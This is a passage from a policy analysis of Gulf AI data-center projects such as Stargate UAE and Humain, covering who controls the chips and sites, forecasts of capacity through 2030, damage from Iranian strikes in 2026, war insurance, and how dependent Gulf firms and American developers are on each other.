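The researchers classified ownership as public, private or a partnership of the two. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there. They started from a list of well-known firms, such as Microsoft and Huawei, and confirmed that each one had this role in the project. Companies that supplied only money or hardware did not count.

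| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company, including in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company elsewhere | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operated fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these accounted for almost half of the investment because they were much larger. American companies had some role, including as hardware suppliers or investors, in projects that made up 68% of all investment and 93% of AI investment. Richardson and colleagues also found American-designed GPUs in every AI project whose GPUs they could identify. Saudi Arabia was one of only five countries with both American and Chinese operators.

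They then estimated how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could reach by law. They took 54% as the share on American soil and added 48% of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76, or 76%.

This worldwide estimate is very rough. The 54% comes from Synergy Research Group's count of hyperscale data centers, while the 48% comes from a sample that also includes small government projects. Investment stands in for compute in the sample, and some of that investment was only planned. More than a third of the sample's investment has no identified operator. If all the unidentified operators were American, the American share of the sample would be 84% and the worldwide estimate would be 93%. The researchers think many Chinese data centers are missing from the data, and including them would lower the estimate.

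Another difficulty is that the definition of an operator covers different kinds of control. The starting list includes Equinix, an American company that mainly rents out space and power in its buildings and does not usually have its tenants' passwords. Under the same definition, both Khazna and Microsoft could count as operators of one building in Abu Dhabi. The 48% therefore includes some companies that can direct the chips and others that control only physical access to them. The search also ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf deals.

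Richardson and colleagues distinguish a legal claim from control, which they say also depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. If a government builds a data center at home but hires a foreign operator, the data center may still fall under foreign law. The study can't show what happens when the operator's government and the host government disagree.

### Legal authority and practical control

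*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) defines sovereignty as practical control. It distinguishes legal sovereignty, which consists of jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to observe the state of the system, make a decision, check it and carry it out. A ministry that owns a data center but has to ask a contractor how much power the site is using has only legal sovereignty. This suggests asking of any state-backed firm whether its own staff could run the site for a month without the foreign partner's staff.

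Cruzes, an engineer at the network equipment company Ciena who wrote the paper independently, also includes power, cooling and fiber connections. Air cooling alone becomes impractical above roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, and AI racks now commonly exceed that, so a site may depend on its water supply as much as on its chips. Training is harder to move than inference, and jobs that can wait, such as large data analyses, are the easiest to move. A tenant that only serves users in Abu Dhabi can therefore leave more easily than one halfway through a training run.

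The paper is a conceptual survey, and its ratings of how portable each kind of work is are qualitative. Its definition also mixes control with capacity. A regional water shortage can keep a site from expanding, but it doesn't give anyone else control of the site. Water and power matter to control when another party can withhold them.

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, uses a definition that is easier to measure. It considers where the data centers are, which bears on the law that applies to them, and the nationalities of their owners and chip suppliers. The definition leaves out passwords and leases, which are seldom public and matter most to what the chips do on a given day.

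### Three arrangements compared

The table applies the six powers to Stargate UAE, to a cluster that Humain owns and runs in Saudi Arabia, and to MGX's share of Aligned, assuming that purchase closed as planned.

| Power | Stargate UAE | Humain's own cluster | MGX's stake in Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title to the site | G42, through Khazna | Humain or a partner | Aligned |
| Title to the chips | Probably G42 | Humain | Aligned's tenants |
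| Software and access keys | OpenAI and Oracle, division unpublished | Humain | Aligned's tenants |
| Right to computing time | Mainly OpenAI | Humain and its customers | The tenants and their customers |
| Replacement chips and updates | Nvidia, no US license for listed buyers | Nvidia, under US license | Chipmakers, no export license at US sites |
| Law | UAE over the site, US over the operators | Saudi Arabia over the site and the firm, US over exports | Mainly US, local law in Latin America |

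At Stargate UAE, the owner of the chips is probably not the company that can direct them. Cisco is providing "zero-trust" security for the project, according to an Abu Dhabi government statement in Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*. This kind of system checks every user and device instead of trusting those already inside the network. If OpenAI and Oracle administer it, G42 could own every chip and still be unable to start a job. If G42 administers any of it, the American companies have less control than the word "operate" suggests. A buyer of this arrangement should ask for a list of the system's administrators.

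Humain, which the crown prince chairs, has far more control over its own machines. In the part of its October 2026 expansion that is not for the unnamed American customer, it alone may hold the site, the chips, the passwords and the computing time. Washington's influence comes from future supplies and any conditions it attached to the license.

Even the license conditions no longer apply to clusters that G42 owns and runs in the UAE. Just Security concludes that the US government now has less visibility into these clusters and less legal authority over them. Agreements may preserve some of that visibility. By February 2026, G42 was building a monitoring system to Washington's specification, according to The Next Web. Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary of state, told a congressional hearing that the system would let American officials confirm how people were accessing G42's clusters. Microsoft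 had already gained the right to audit G42's use of American technology under its 2024 agreement. Monitoring and audits can reveal misuse but can't stop a computing job, so Washington would have to respond with sanctions, limits on future chip supplies or pressure on Abu Dhabi.

A minority stake gives much less control over the machines than either of these. It can bring a board seat, which provides information and a vote. Microsoft, for example, has a minority stake in G42, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office's report on G42's last board meeting of 2025 listed Microsoft's president as one of six members besides the chairman. MGX's stake in Aligned could similarly let it see the company's budgets, but Aligned's tenants hold the passwords to the machines. The shareholders' agreement would show whether MGX can also veto large decisions, such as a sale of the company.

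The host government can also limit such a stake. A US committee that reviews foreign investments on security grounds approved G42's investment in the chipmaker Cerebras, according to Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reported that Cerebras later dropped G42 from its list of investors as it prepared to go public, but still counted G42 as its biggest customer.

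For a firm that wants to use compute, a small lease can be more useful than a share in a large landlord. G42's subsidiary Core42 leased 20 megawatts in a converted office building in Minneapolis, according to Bloomberg's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026). That is enough for about 10,000 Blackwell GPUs. If Core42 installs and runs the machines, it can decide what they are used for, which MGX can't do with any of Aligned's 5 gigawatts despite its share in the company. But the Minneapolis site is subject to American law and relies on American electricity, so the US government could close it much more easily than one in Abu Dhabi.

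### What a landlord state can do

American officials answered early worries about the Abu Dhabi campus by pointing to its operators. "American companies will operate the data centers," Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a May 2025 U.S. Department of Commerce announcement. He added on social media that the U.S. government would authorize such sites only if it had approved their operators and cloud providers, according to The National (2025). On this view, the UAE owns the site but has no control over what happens inside.

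The announcement reserved the computing for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", and an approved provider need not be American. BIS has since put Core42, a cloud provider, on its list of approved providers. Even where Americans run everything, the claim of American control holds only for directing the chips. The host state can still stop the chips, in several ways that don't require access to the computer systems.

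Cutting off electricity is the quickest way to exert control over a data center. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full campus could use a quarter as much power as the UAE currently does. Companies that the Abu Dhabi government controls supply the emirate's electricity. Backup generators usually have fuel for a day or two, so a tenant could save its work and shut down in an orderly way, but could not keep a campus running for long. Abu Dhabi would lose rent and alarm every other tenant if it cut the power.

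The state also controls who can get to the data center. It issues visas to foreign engineers, and its police can enter the building. The Straits Times reported that after the Iranian attacks, Emirati authorities began considering air defenses for the campus, underground construction, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. A tenant can object to such plans or leave, but it can't choose a site or install missile interceptors without the government.

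Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, said in Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* that in a serious quarrel the Gulf states could freeze payments or "even try to seize control of the chips." Using the chips would be harder than seizing them, because engineers would have to wipe the servers, reinstall the software and rebuild the network's settings, which could take skilled staff weeks. OpenAI's models should remain unreadable if it had encrypted them properly and kept the keys elsewhere, although researchers have shown that attackers with physical access can defeat some of the protections in modern servers. A forced takeover of the first site would also happen near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts troops from the tenant's home country, the United States.

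Courts give the host a slower kind of power. The contracts for Stargate UAE are not public, but large contracts in Abu Dhabi often provide for English law or foreign arbitration. Even if OpenAI won an award from an arbitrator in London, it would need an Emirati court to enforce it in Abu Dhabi. It might do better to pursue G42's property abroad, including Core42's equipment in the United States. Some Gulf governments have proposed "digital embassies", data centers where a foreign government's own law would apply to its data. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* lists them among the region's attractions. Digital embassies would reduce the host's legal claims as long as the host kept its promise, but the buildings would still be on the host's land and grid.

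Lease renewal matters more as the lease nears its end. Under a 15-year lease, a tenant whose chips last five years would fill the building with chips three times, and it could leave whenever a set needed replacing instead of buying another. When the lease expires, the landlord can raise the rent or choose another tenant. If G42 owns the chips as well as the building, it could also keep and run them itself. The chips would be old by then, but G42 would not need to import new ones. American export law also covers transfers to a new user within a country, so G42 might still need US government permission to take over the chips if it had lost its place on the approved list.

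## Forecasting how much announced capacity will be built

Most of the Gulf capacity in these deals does not exist yet. The Abu Dhabi campus and Humain's Saudi sites would total 8 gigawatts, and by December 2026 G42 had finished buildings for the first 0.2 gigawatts of the campus. Forecasters have to start from what the firms have delivered so far and then consider what could slow the rest.

### Targets and deliveries

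The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the 5-gigawatt campus in May 2025, when work began on its first gigawatt. The planned 5 gigawatts have no firm completion date, but the first 200 megawatts had one. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported in June that this first phase would be operational before the end of the year. In September Khazna still planned to start it up in the fourth quarter, according to a Bloomberg report that the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah (2026) carried in Arabic.

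Khazna has finished the buildings within that period, but the computers may not be ready in time. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on December 8 that the two buildings were complete. A day later, MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) described commissioning as only beginning. During commissioning, engineers test the power, cooling and backup systems, often with electric heaters in place of servers, before installing billions of dollars' worth of chips. No one has publicly confirmed that chips are installed at the campus. CoreWeave has needed between a few weeks and three months to install its chips, so the first half of 2027 is a reasonable guess for when installation will be finished in Abu Dhabi.

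Humain has AI chips in operation, but the number is not public. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported in September that Humain's venture with AMD and Cisco was serving customers with AMD's MI355X chips and planned to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027. Humain also runs an inference site with Groq, which Semafor reported had users in more than 130 countries by August 2025. Humain had not disclosed its existing capacity at that point.

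Its targets are much better known, and they have grown.

| Date of announcement | Humain's target |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Up to 500 megawatts of Nvidia systems within five years |
| August 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034 |
| November 2025 | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years, in Saudi Arabia and the United States |
| September 2026 | More than 6 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia, with no date in the report |
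| November 2026 | 3 gigawatts by 2030 |

The target for 2030 rose by more than half in fifteen months, during which a war broke out in the region. In October 2026, Humain added 84 megawatts to its Nvidia plans, less than 3% of that target. According to EconoTimes, the first 14 megawatts were due to start in the last quarter of 2026, followed by 50 for the unnamed American customer in June 2027 and 20 for Humain's own cloud that July or August. The last two stages still depended on final agreements.

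Khazna took 19 months from the ground-breaking to complete the campus's first 200 megawatts, or about 10 megawatts a month. To complete the other 4,800 by the end of 2030, it would need to average 100 a month. Builders get faster because they can copy a design and work on several buildings at once, and Khazna was also finishing a separate 100-megawatt site in Ajman at the same time. But Telecompaper reported in December that contractors were only starting to mobilize for the campus's next phase. If that phase takes as long as the first, it will open in mid-2028, which makes Epoch AI's projection of a gigawatt by early 2028 look optimistic.

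### Money

At Epoch's estimate of $38 million per megawatt including chips, the announced 8 gigawatts would cost about $300 billion. Analysys Mason's *Accelerated investment in AI data centres in the GCC region* (2025) counted about a tenth of that, a little over $30 billion, in announced spending on AI data centers through 2030 in the six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council, which include Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar. That would pay for about 800 megawatts with chips, or 2 to 3 gigawatts of buildings alone. The count dates from December 2025 and must have missed some projects, and tenants who bring their own chips would cover much of the difference.

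Analysys Mason, a consulting firm that has advised on Humain's data center ventures, estimates the investment in the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE at $8 billion to $10 billion. Epoch estimates $7.6 billion for the first fifth alone. Analysys Mason's figure makes sense only if it leaves out most of the chips, so anyone comparing budgets should first check whether they include chips.

Humain has less money in hand than its targets require. In September 2026 it was planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to Al Eqtisadiah. If lenders covered 70% of each project's cost, as in the earlier example of an anchor tenant, $2.5 billion would be enough to build about 220 megawatts of capacity, including chips. BTW Media reported that Humain's framework with Infra, for up to $1.2 billion, covers as much as 250 megawatts. That is less than $5 million per megawatt,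 under half the usual cost of an empty data center.

The owners are rich enough to provide much more if they choose. The Public Investment Fund has close to a trillion dollars in assets, but most of that is in companies, land and construction projects it can't quickly sell. The war has also strained government budgets. The Next Web reported that about three months into the war, oil cost around $100 a barrel and the Strait of Hormuz was still closed. Gulf states could therefore get a high price for their oil but had trouble shipping it. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, accepts that their finances are tighter but argues that the case for building AI data centers in the Gulf has not changed. That may be right for projects under way, but a finance ministry short of cash would find it easiest to postpone the phases nobody has started.

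### Power, chips and customers

The grid can probably support the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. If the full campus would use a quarter as much power as the UAE does now, as Zanon reported, one gigawatt would use about a twentieth. The headline of a press release on IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), therefore cannot be about total demand, but it may be about the growth in demand that planners had expected, which would make it plausible. The later gigawatts are harder to support because they would need several large new power plants, and gas turbine makers have had years-long waiting lists.

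The known commitment in Saudi Arabia is smaller. Semafor reported that by August 2025 Humain had secured electricity for one 100-megawatt data center and was still talking to the energy minister and power companies about the rest. It may have secured more since. An announced grid connection would be better evidence than another chipmaker agreement that the 3 gigawatts will be built.

Chip supply matters mostly through Humain's and G42's place in the queue for chips. Humain's October plan works out to about 3.1 kilowatts per chip (84,000 kilowatts for 27,000 chips). At that rate, 200 megawatts can power about 64,000 chips and 5 gigawatts about 1.6 million. The average is higher than a Blackwell's 2 kilowatts because Humain plans for three-quarters of its chips to be Vera Rubins, which draw more power and do more computation. If the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi get Blackwells, as Epoch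 expects, they will hold closer to 100,000 chips.

Analysys Mason forecasts about 100 gigawatts of AI data centers worldwide in 2030, up from less than 25 in December 2025. That growth would take about 24 million chips at 3.1 kilowatts each, and the whole Abu Dhabi campus would need about 7% of them. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in large quantities. When memory is short, chipmakers tend to serve their largest and longest-standing customers first. G42 and Humain are not among those customers and have also had to wait for export permission. So shortages are more likely to delay their sites than to stop them.

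A lack of customers may limit construction the most. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, told Semafor in August 2025 that the company had sold all its capacity, including what was under construction. But only about 1% of its customers for AI processing were in Saudi Arabia. Selling out a small site to foreign customers doesn't show that Humain could fill 3 gigawatts, and those customers can go elsewhere. A Bloomberg columnist cited by Semafor compared the kingdom's plans with China's data center boom, which left nearly 80% of the computing power unused.

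OpenAI, the most important tenant in Abu Dhabi, has cut back its plans for Stargate sites in other countries and dropped the name from newer projects, Al Eqtisadiah reported. The Emirati campus has reportedly stopped using the name for its first phase too. An OpenAI spokesman said the company was making good progress in the UAE, and Khazna said it had seen no slowdown in demand. But Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, warned that without long commitments from Western cloud companies, the Gulf's giant projects could end up as expensive buildings with no servers in them.

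### What the war damaged

Iran attacked the Gulf's data centers repeatedly in 2026, and some of the damage was permanent. In early March, its drones hit two Amazon sites in the UAE, and another landed near one in Bahrain. Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage (Fortune, 2026). It warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The Stack reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app went down during the outage, although the bank blamed a regional IT disruption and did not name Amazon.

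The Nation's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reported a second disruption in Bahrain later that month. It also cited Reuters, which called the strike in the UAE the first known military action to disrupt a big American technology company's data center. Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon then told customers its UAE region could not reliably support their applications, advised them to move to other regions and suspended some billing.

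The attacks resumed in July. Iranian forces hit a data center belonging to Batelco, Bahrain's telecom company, on July 18 and 21, and Amazon's site at Zallaq on July 24, according to the conflict monitor ACLED. The Batelco building also hosted Amazon's cloud services. CFi.CN (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reported these dates and said European satellite images confirmed damage at two Amazon sites in Bahrain.

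In September Amazon gave up on part of the network. It could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Nor could it repair that zone or the Bahrain network, according to *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (Cabral, 2026). Amazon builds several zones in each region so that customers can survive the loss of one, but the damage in Bahrain hit several, more than Amazon had designed the system to withstand.

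This weakens the case for spreading the Abu Dhabi campus over several sites. A country at war can aim at all of them, and an attacker who reached several zones in Bahrain could presumably do the same in the UAE. Separate sites would still protect against a fire or a power cut and make it harder to destroy everything in one attack. A copy in another Emirati zone would have saved the data lost in the UAE, but customers in Bahrain needed a copy outside Bahrain. Keeping copies of OpenAI's models abroad would protect the models, but the chips would still be exposed to attack.

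The war disrupted construction much less. Al Eqtisadiah reported that work on the Abu Dhabi campus continued after the companies took steps to protect their workers at the height of the fighting. No public report describes a hit on the campus. Saudi projects also continued, and Amazon and Microsoft reaffirmed theirs in late summer. However, distance from Iran gives Humain only limited protection. In December, MEED listed a story about repairs to Riyadh's Kingdom Centre skyscraper after a strike by the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen.

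### Insurers and investors

War insurance in the Gulf has become so scarce that owners now carry nearly all the risk themselves. Ordinary commercial policies exclude armed conflict, so developers buy separate cover. Hoffman (2026), in *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*, reported figures from Joe Peiser, an executive at the insurance broker Aon. The price of a policy for $100 million of damage rose from $250,000 a year before the war to $5 million in April. The most cover a data center developer could buy for one property fell from $3 billion to about $100 million.

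A 200-megawatt site costs $2 billion to $3 billion without chips. Before the war, its owner could have insured the whole building for $5 million to $8 million a year. At the April price, the same cover would cost $100 million to $150 million a year, if it were available. At the rent used in the earlier example, the building might earn $360 million a year. In practice, the owner could insure no more than 5% of the building, or little over 1% of the building and chips combined. Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026) also describes insurers excluding more places and canceling policies at short notice. These prices date from the spring and will have changed since, but new strikes in July and September gave insurers little reason to lower them.

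Banks rarely lend against a building that nobody will insure unless someone else guarantees the loan, which a sovereign wealth fund can do but a private developer usually can't. Pure Data Center Group, a private developer, paused its investment decisions in the Middle East, according to The Next Web. An adviser at FTI Capital Advisors said in Al Eqtisadiah's report that local investors carried on, while some foreign investors went ahead and others waited. One large private equity firm was looking for Gulf data centers to buy and resell later. The war may therefore reduce the total capacity built while raising state-backed firms' share of it.

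### Three cases for 2030

In the slow case, Khazna would keep adding capacity to the campus at the rate of the first 19 months, bringing it to about 0.7 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Humain would complete only the projects for which it has announced both a size and a partner or customer: the 84 megawatts with Nvidia, the first 100 with AMD and Cisco, and 50 each with AWS and Nebius. These total roughly 0.3 gigawatts.

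In the middle case, the campus reaches 2 gigawatts, with 1 intended for OpenAI and 1 for other tenants. Khazna would have to build more than three times as fast as it has so far. Humain reaches 1 gigawatt, a third of its target, and would need several new leases and far more capital than it has raised to do so. The full case assumes that both firms build all they have announced and that the campus is complete by 2030.

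Analysys Mason based its 100-gigawatt figure on worldwide chip shipments. Chips that don't go to the Gulf would mostly go elsewhere, so the total can stay fixed across the cases.

| Case for the end of 2030 | Abu Dhabi campus | Humain | Chips at 3.1 kW each | Share of 100 GW | Share of 200 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.7 GW | 0.3 GW | 320,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Middle | 2 GW | 1 GW | 960,000 | 3% | 1.5% |
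| Full | 5 GW | 3 GW | 2.6 million | 8% | 4% |

The last column is included because 100 gigawatts may be too low. The world's AI compute recently grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If chips do 26% more work per watt each year, as Epoch assumes, power use is roughly doubling annually and would pass 100 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Shortages of power and money will probably slow that growth, but if the world total still exceeds 100 gigawatts, every Gulf share would fall in proportion.

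The most likely result is around 2 gigawatts, between the slow and middle cases. Analysys Mason expects the Gulf states' share of AI capacity to eventually match their share of the world economy, about 2%, which suggests a similar capacity for the whole region. The full case has perhaps a one in twenty chance. It needs a tenfold increase in building speed, some $300 billion, large new power plants and a lasting end to the attacks, and would miss its target without any one of these. The result could also fall below the slow case, since a single successful strike on the campus could destroy more capacity than Khazna adds in a year.

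These cases leave out Microsoft's data centers in the UAE, everything the Gulf firms own or rent abroad, and Qatar, whose 300,000 permitted chips would add 0.6 to 0.9 gigawatts.

### Counting only what the firms would control

The shares fall sharply if they include only the machines that G42 or Humain could direct, meaning those for which the firm has both the passwords and the right to the computing time. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is mainly for OpenAI, so it counts as zero. A fifth is a reasonable starting point for the rest of the campus, because that was G42's part of the chip quota reported in 2025. Humain's share can be estimated from its October expansion, where it keeps about 40% if the American customer takes 50 of the 84 megawatts and Humain runs the other 34.

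| Case for the end of 2030 | G42 | Humain | Total | Share of 100 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 0.1 GW | 0.1 GW | 0.1% |
| Middle | 0.2 GW | 0.4 GW | 0.6 GW | 0.6% |
| Full | 0.8 GW | 1.2 GW | 2 GW | 2% |

In the middle case, the two firms together would control about a third as much capacity as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, which was 1.9 gigawatts. In the full case, they would control slightly more than OpenAI had then, but they would reach that level five years later, when the leading developers will have much more.

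The one-fifth share assigned to G42 is the least reliable number in the table, because the quota no longer applies and G42 might keep more of the campus for itself, especially if foreign tenants stay away. If G42 controlled half of the last 4 gigawatts, the full case would rise from 2% to 3.2%. The leases for the second gigawatt will therefore reveal more about state control than the opening of the first. G42 had announced no leases for the second gigawatt by early December 2026.

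## Judging how dependent each side is on the other

G42 and Humain are likely to control only a small share of the world's compute. A small share can still bring influence if someone else can't do without it, but it can lose most of its value if a supplier withdraws. In the Gulf deals, the two sides depend on each other for different things and over different lengths of time.

### A method for measuring dependence

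The first step is to list what each party supplies to the other. For each item, estimate how long the party that receives it could carry on with what it already has, and how long it would need to find a replacement. If the replacement takes longer, the party loses money in between:

loss = (replacement time − time it can manage) × loss per month + extra cost of the replacement

Suppose a hospital keeps its records with a foreign cloud provider. It has a local copy that lets it work normally for one month, but moving to another provider takes four months and costs $1 million. If each month of disruption costs $2 million, a cut-off would cost (4 − 1) × 2 + 1 = $7 million. Without the local copy, it would cost $9 million.

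Dividing each party's loss by its income makes the losses comparable. The party with the smaller relative loss has more leverage, if it is willing to bear that loss. The party that cuts the other off usually loses something too, as when a landlord evicts a tenant and stops collecting rent.

### What earlier cut-offs show

Companies and governments have withdrawn digital services and chips often enough to give a rough idea of how much warning to expect. In September 2025, Microsoft stopped providing some cloud and AI services to the Israeli military. Zalayat (2026), in *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil*, attributes the decision to international pressure over the war in Gaza and thinks it illustrates why Gulf states want their own systems. About seven weeks earlier, the Guardian had reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers.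 The unit reportedly moved its data within days. It got its warning from the press rather than through its contract, and could act on it because it had somewhere else to put the data.

OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice in June 2024 before it blocked developers in China from its models. Chinese companies offered to take over those customers almost at once, so the loss was small for anyone whose product could run on another model. Some suppliers give no notice. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Scale AI, which hires people to label training data, shut whole countries out of its platform overnight without explanation. Those shut out were workers, but a company can close customers' accounts just as fast. A lawsuit can sometimes help, as in Nayara's dispute with Microsoft.

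A chip cut-off, by contrast, stops new deliveries but leaves the buyer's existing chips running. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to sell its H20 chip to China. Chinese companies got no warning that deliveries would stop. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the earlier rules and expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders. Three months later, the government said it would grant licenses after all.

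Huawei's experience shows how long a replacement can take. In May 2020, the United States barred chip factories that used American technology from making Huawei's own designs without a license, and allowed 120 days to finish orders already in production. Huawei stockpiled what it could, but did not sell a phone with a comparably advanced Chinese-made processor until August 2023, more than three years later. Huawei is one of the world's most capable chip designers and had the Chinese government's support, so a Gulf firm would probably take longer.

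A customer could lose a cloud service within hours or weeks, so it should prepare by keeping copies elsewhere. Losing the supply of chips does little harm in the first month but a great deal over several years.

### What the state-backed firm needs

G42 and Humain could run their installed chips for years without new deliveries, but they would quickly fall behind. If the world's compute keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, a firm that starts with 1% of it and adds no chips would have about 0.38% after one year and 0.15% after two.

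China is the only plausible source of replacements for American chips. Zalayat reports that Chinese equipment and technological services cost tens of percent less than American ones and usually come without conditions on human rights or military use. All three Gulf states still buy some. But Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and want most of their country's chips themselves. Turning to Huawei could also end any remaining access the Gulf states have to American chips. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had to physically separate their Blackwell systems from Huawei equipment before Washington approved the 2025 sales.

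The firms also need American software. Nvidia's NeMo tools for building models are free for developers, but running them in a commercial service requires a license. Yew and colleagues give a list price starting at $4,500 per GPU per year, which would come to about $158 million a year for 35,000 chips. The fee is small compared with the price of the chips. Switching would cost more, because engineers would have to rewrite and retest software built around Nvidia's products. Many of those engineers are foreigners, and Zalayat warns that they could leave in a crisis.

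Customers may be the firms' most immediate need. If G42 owns the chips in the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, it probably paid around $5 billion for them. Spread over five years, that is more than $80 million a month, whether or not anyone uses them. Abu Dhabi could cover the loss on unused chips for a long time, but the chips would be losing value in the meantime.

### What the American developer needs

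OpenAI could do without the Abu Dhabi site more easily than G42 could do without OpenAI. The first phase's 253,000 H100-equivalents equal about 15% of the compute OpenAI used in December 2025. If OpenAI's compute has since grown as fast as the world's, that share would now be nearer 6%. OpenAI could move inference to other sites within hours if it had spare capacity, and it could resume an interrupted training run elsewhere from the last saved copy. Permanently replacing the capacity would take longer, because Khazna needed 19 months to put up the first buildings and a new site might take as long.

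This dependence could grow. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will have 2 million H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would again be about 15% of OpenAI's compute if the company's compute grows as fast as the world's. Losing that much at once could force OpenAI to ration its services for months.

Investment creates a weaker dependence than leased capacity, because an investor that has bought newly issued shares can sell them but can't take its money back out of the company. A developer that relies on Gulf funds is vulnerable when it next needs to raise money. Zalayat estimates that the ruling families of Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar control roughly $3.5 trillion in sovereign wealth, so few other investors could replace them quickly in a very large funding round. The same rulers have promised to invest more than $3 trillion in the United States. That is over 85% of the sovereign wealth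 they control, much of which is already invested, so the promises can't all represent new money.

### What other countries would need

Most countries have little AI computing of their own to fall back on. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) recorded where three large American and three large Chinese cloud providers rent out AI chips. It divided the world into the "Compute North", where customers can rent chips suited to training, the "Compute South", where the chips are better suited to inference, and the "Compute Desert", where there are no AI chips for public rent. A later count, described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions, spread across 33 countries, of which 24 could support training. Brazil was the only one in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa.

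The census shows where a customer can rent chips, but not how many each region has, which may be a few hundred or a hundred thousand. It also leaves out compute, such as Stargate UAE, that a company keeps for itself or leases to a single customer. The census is therefore useful for judging where a ministry in Nairobi could rent compute, but it is a poor measure of national power.

G42 wants to serve such customers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, has said the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* notes that this figure is not a count of users, that no method for it has been published, and that G42's announcement names no overseas customers. A third country that signed up would depend on at least the UAE as host, the company that runs the service, and the US government, which controls the supply of chips.

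Building at home is affordable on a small scale. At Epoch's cost per megawatt for Abu Dhabi, a cluster of 1,024 H100s would cost about $50 million. It could run a few open models for essential public services, but it couldn't replace a large commercial provider. Its emissions would also depend on the local grid. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a cluster of this size would emit 14,330 tons of carbon dioxide a year in Bangladesh, 9,624 in the UAE and 412 in Sweden. If Bangladesh rented the same capacity instead of building it, emissions would be a third lower in Abu Dhabi and 97% lower in Sweden.

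| Who depends | On what | How long it could manage | Likely replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 or Humain | New American chips | Years, with a shrinking share | Chinese chips, in short supply |
| G42 or Humain | Foreign tenants | As long as the state covers the losses | Other tenants, perhaps at lower rent |
| OpenAI | Leased capacity in Abu Dhabi | Hours or days, longer with spare capacity elsewhere | Other cloud providers, or a new site in one to two years |
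| American developers | Gulf capital | Until the next funding round | Other investors, possibly on worse terms |
| A third country | AI services hosted in the Gulf | Hours to weeks | Another cloud, or a small cluster at home |

At present, the Gulf firms have more to lose than their American partners. The balance would shift if a developer came to depend on the Gulf for a large part of its compute, or if chips became easier to get than electricity.

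### The comparison with oil concessions

Saudi Arabia's oil industry is a precedent for a state that begins by collecting rent and ends up as the owner. In 1933, the country granted an American company a concession, which gave it exclusive rights to extract oil from an area in return for payments. The state obtained half of the profits in 1950, bought a quarter of the operation, by then called Aramco, in 1973, and owned all of it by 1980. According to Zalayat, the Saudi government wants Humain to do for AI what Aramco did for oil, by controlling every stage of the business.

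Yew and colleagues use this history mainly as a warning that ownership may bring little control. The oil companies spoke of partnership and modernization, much as Nvidia does when it promotes "sovereign AI", but kept the technical knowledge to themselves. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company (later BP) calculated the government's royalties with formulas whose complexity helped it manage disputes without giving up control. Contracts in the 1970s gave producing countries more formal authority, but many lacked the access and expertise to check what the companies were doing. Local training had mostly taught people to operate one supplier's machines.

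This part of the comparison fits the Gulf deals well, because a state can own a data center that only foreigners know how to run. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology a partner actually transfers, and counting training in one vendor's tools separately from skills that work with any vendor's. Aramco now scores its suppliers in a similar way, by the training, research and salaries they provide in Saudi Arabia. Humain could score AWS and Nvidia similarly.

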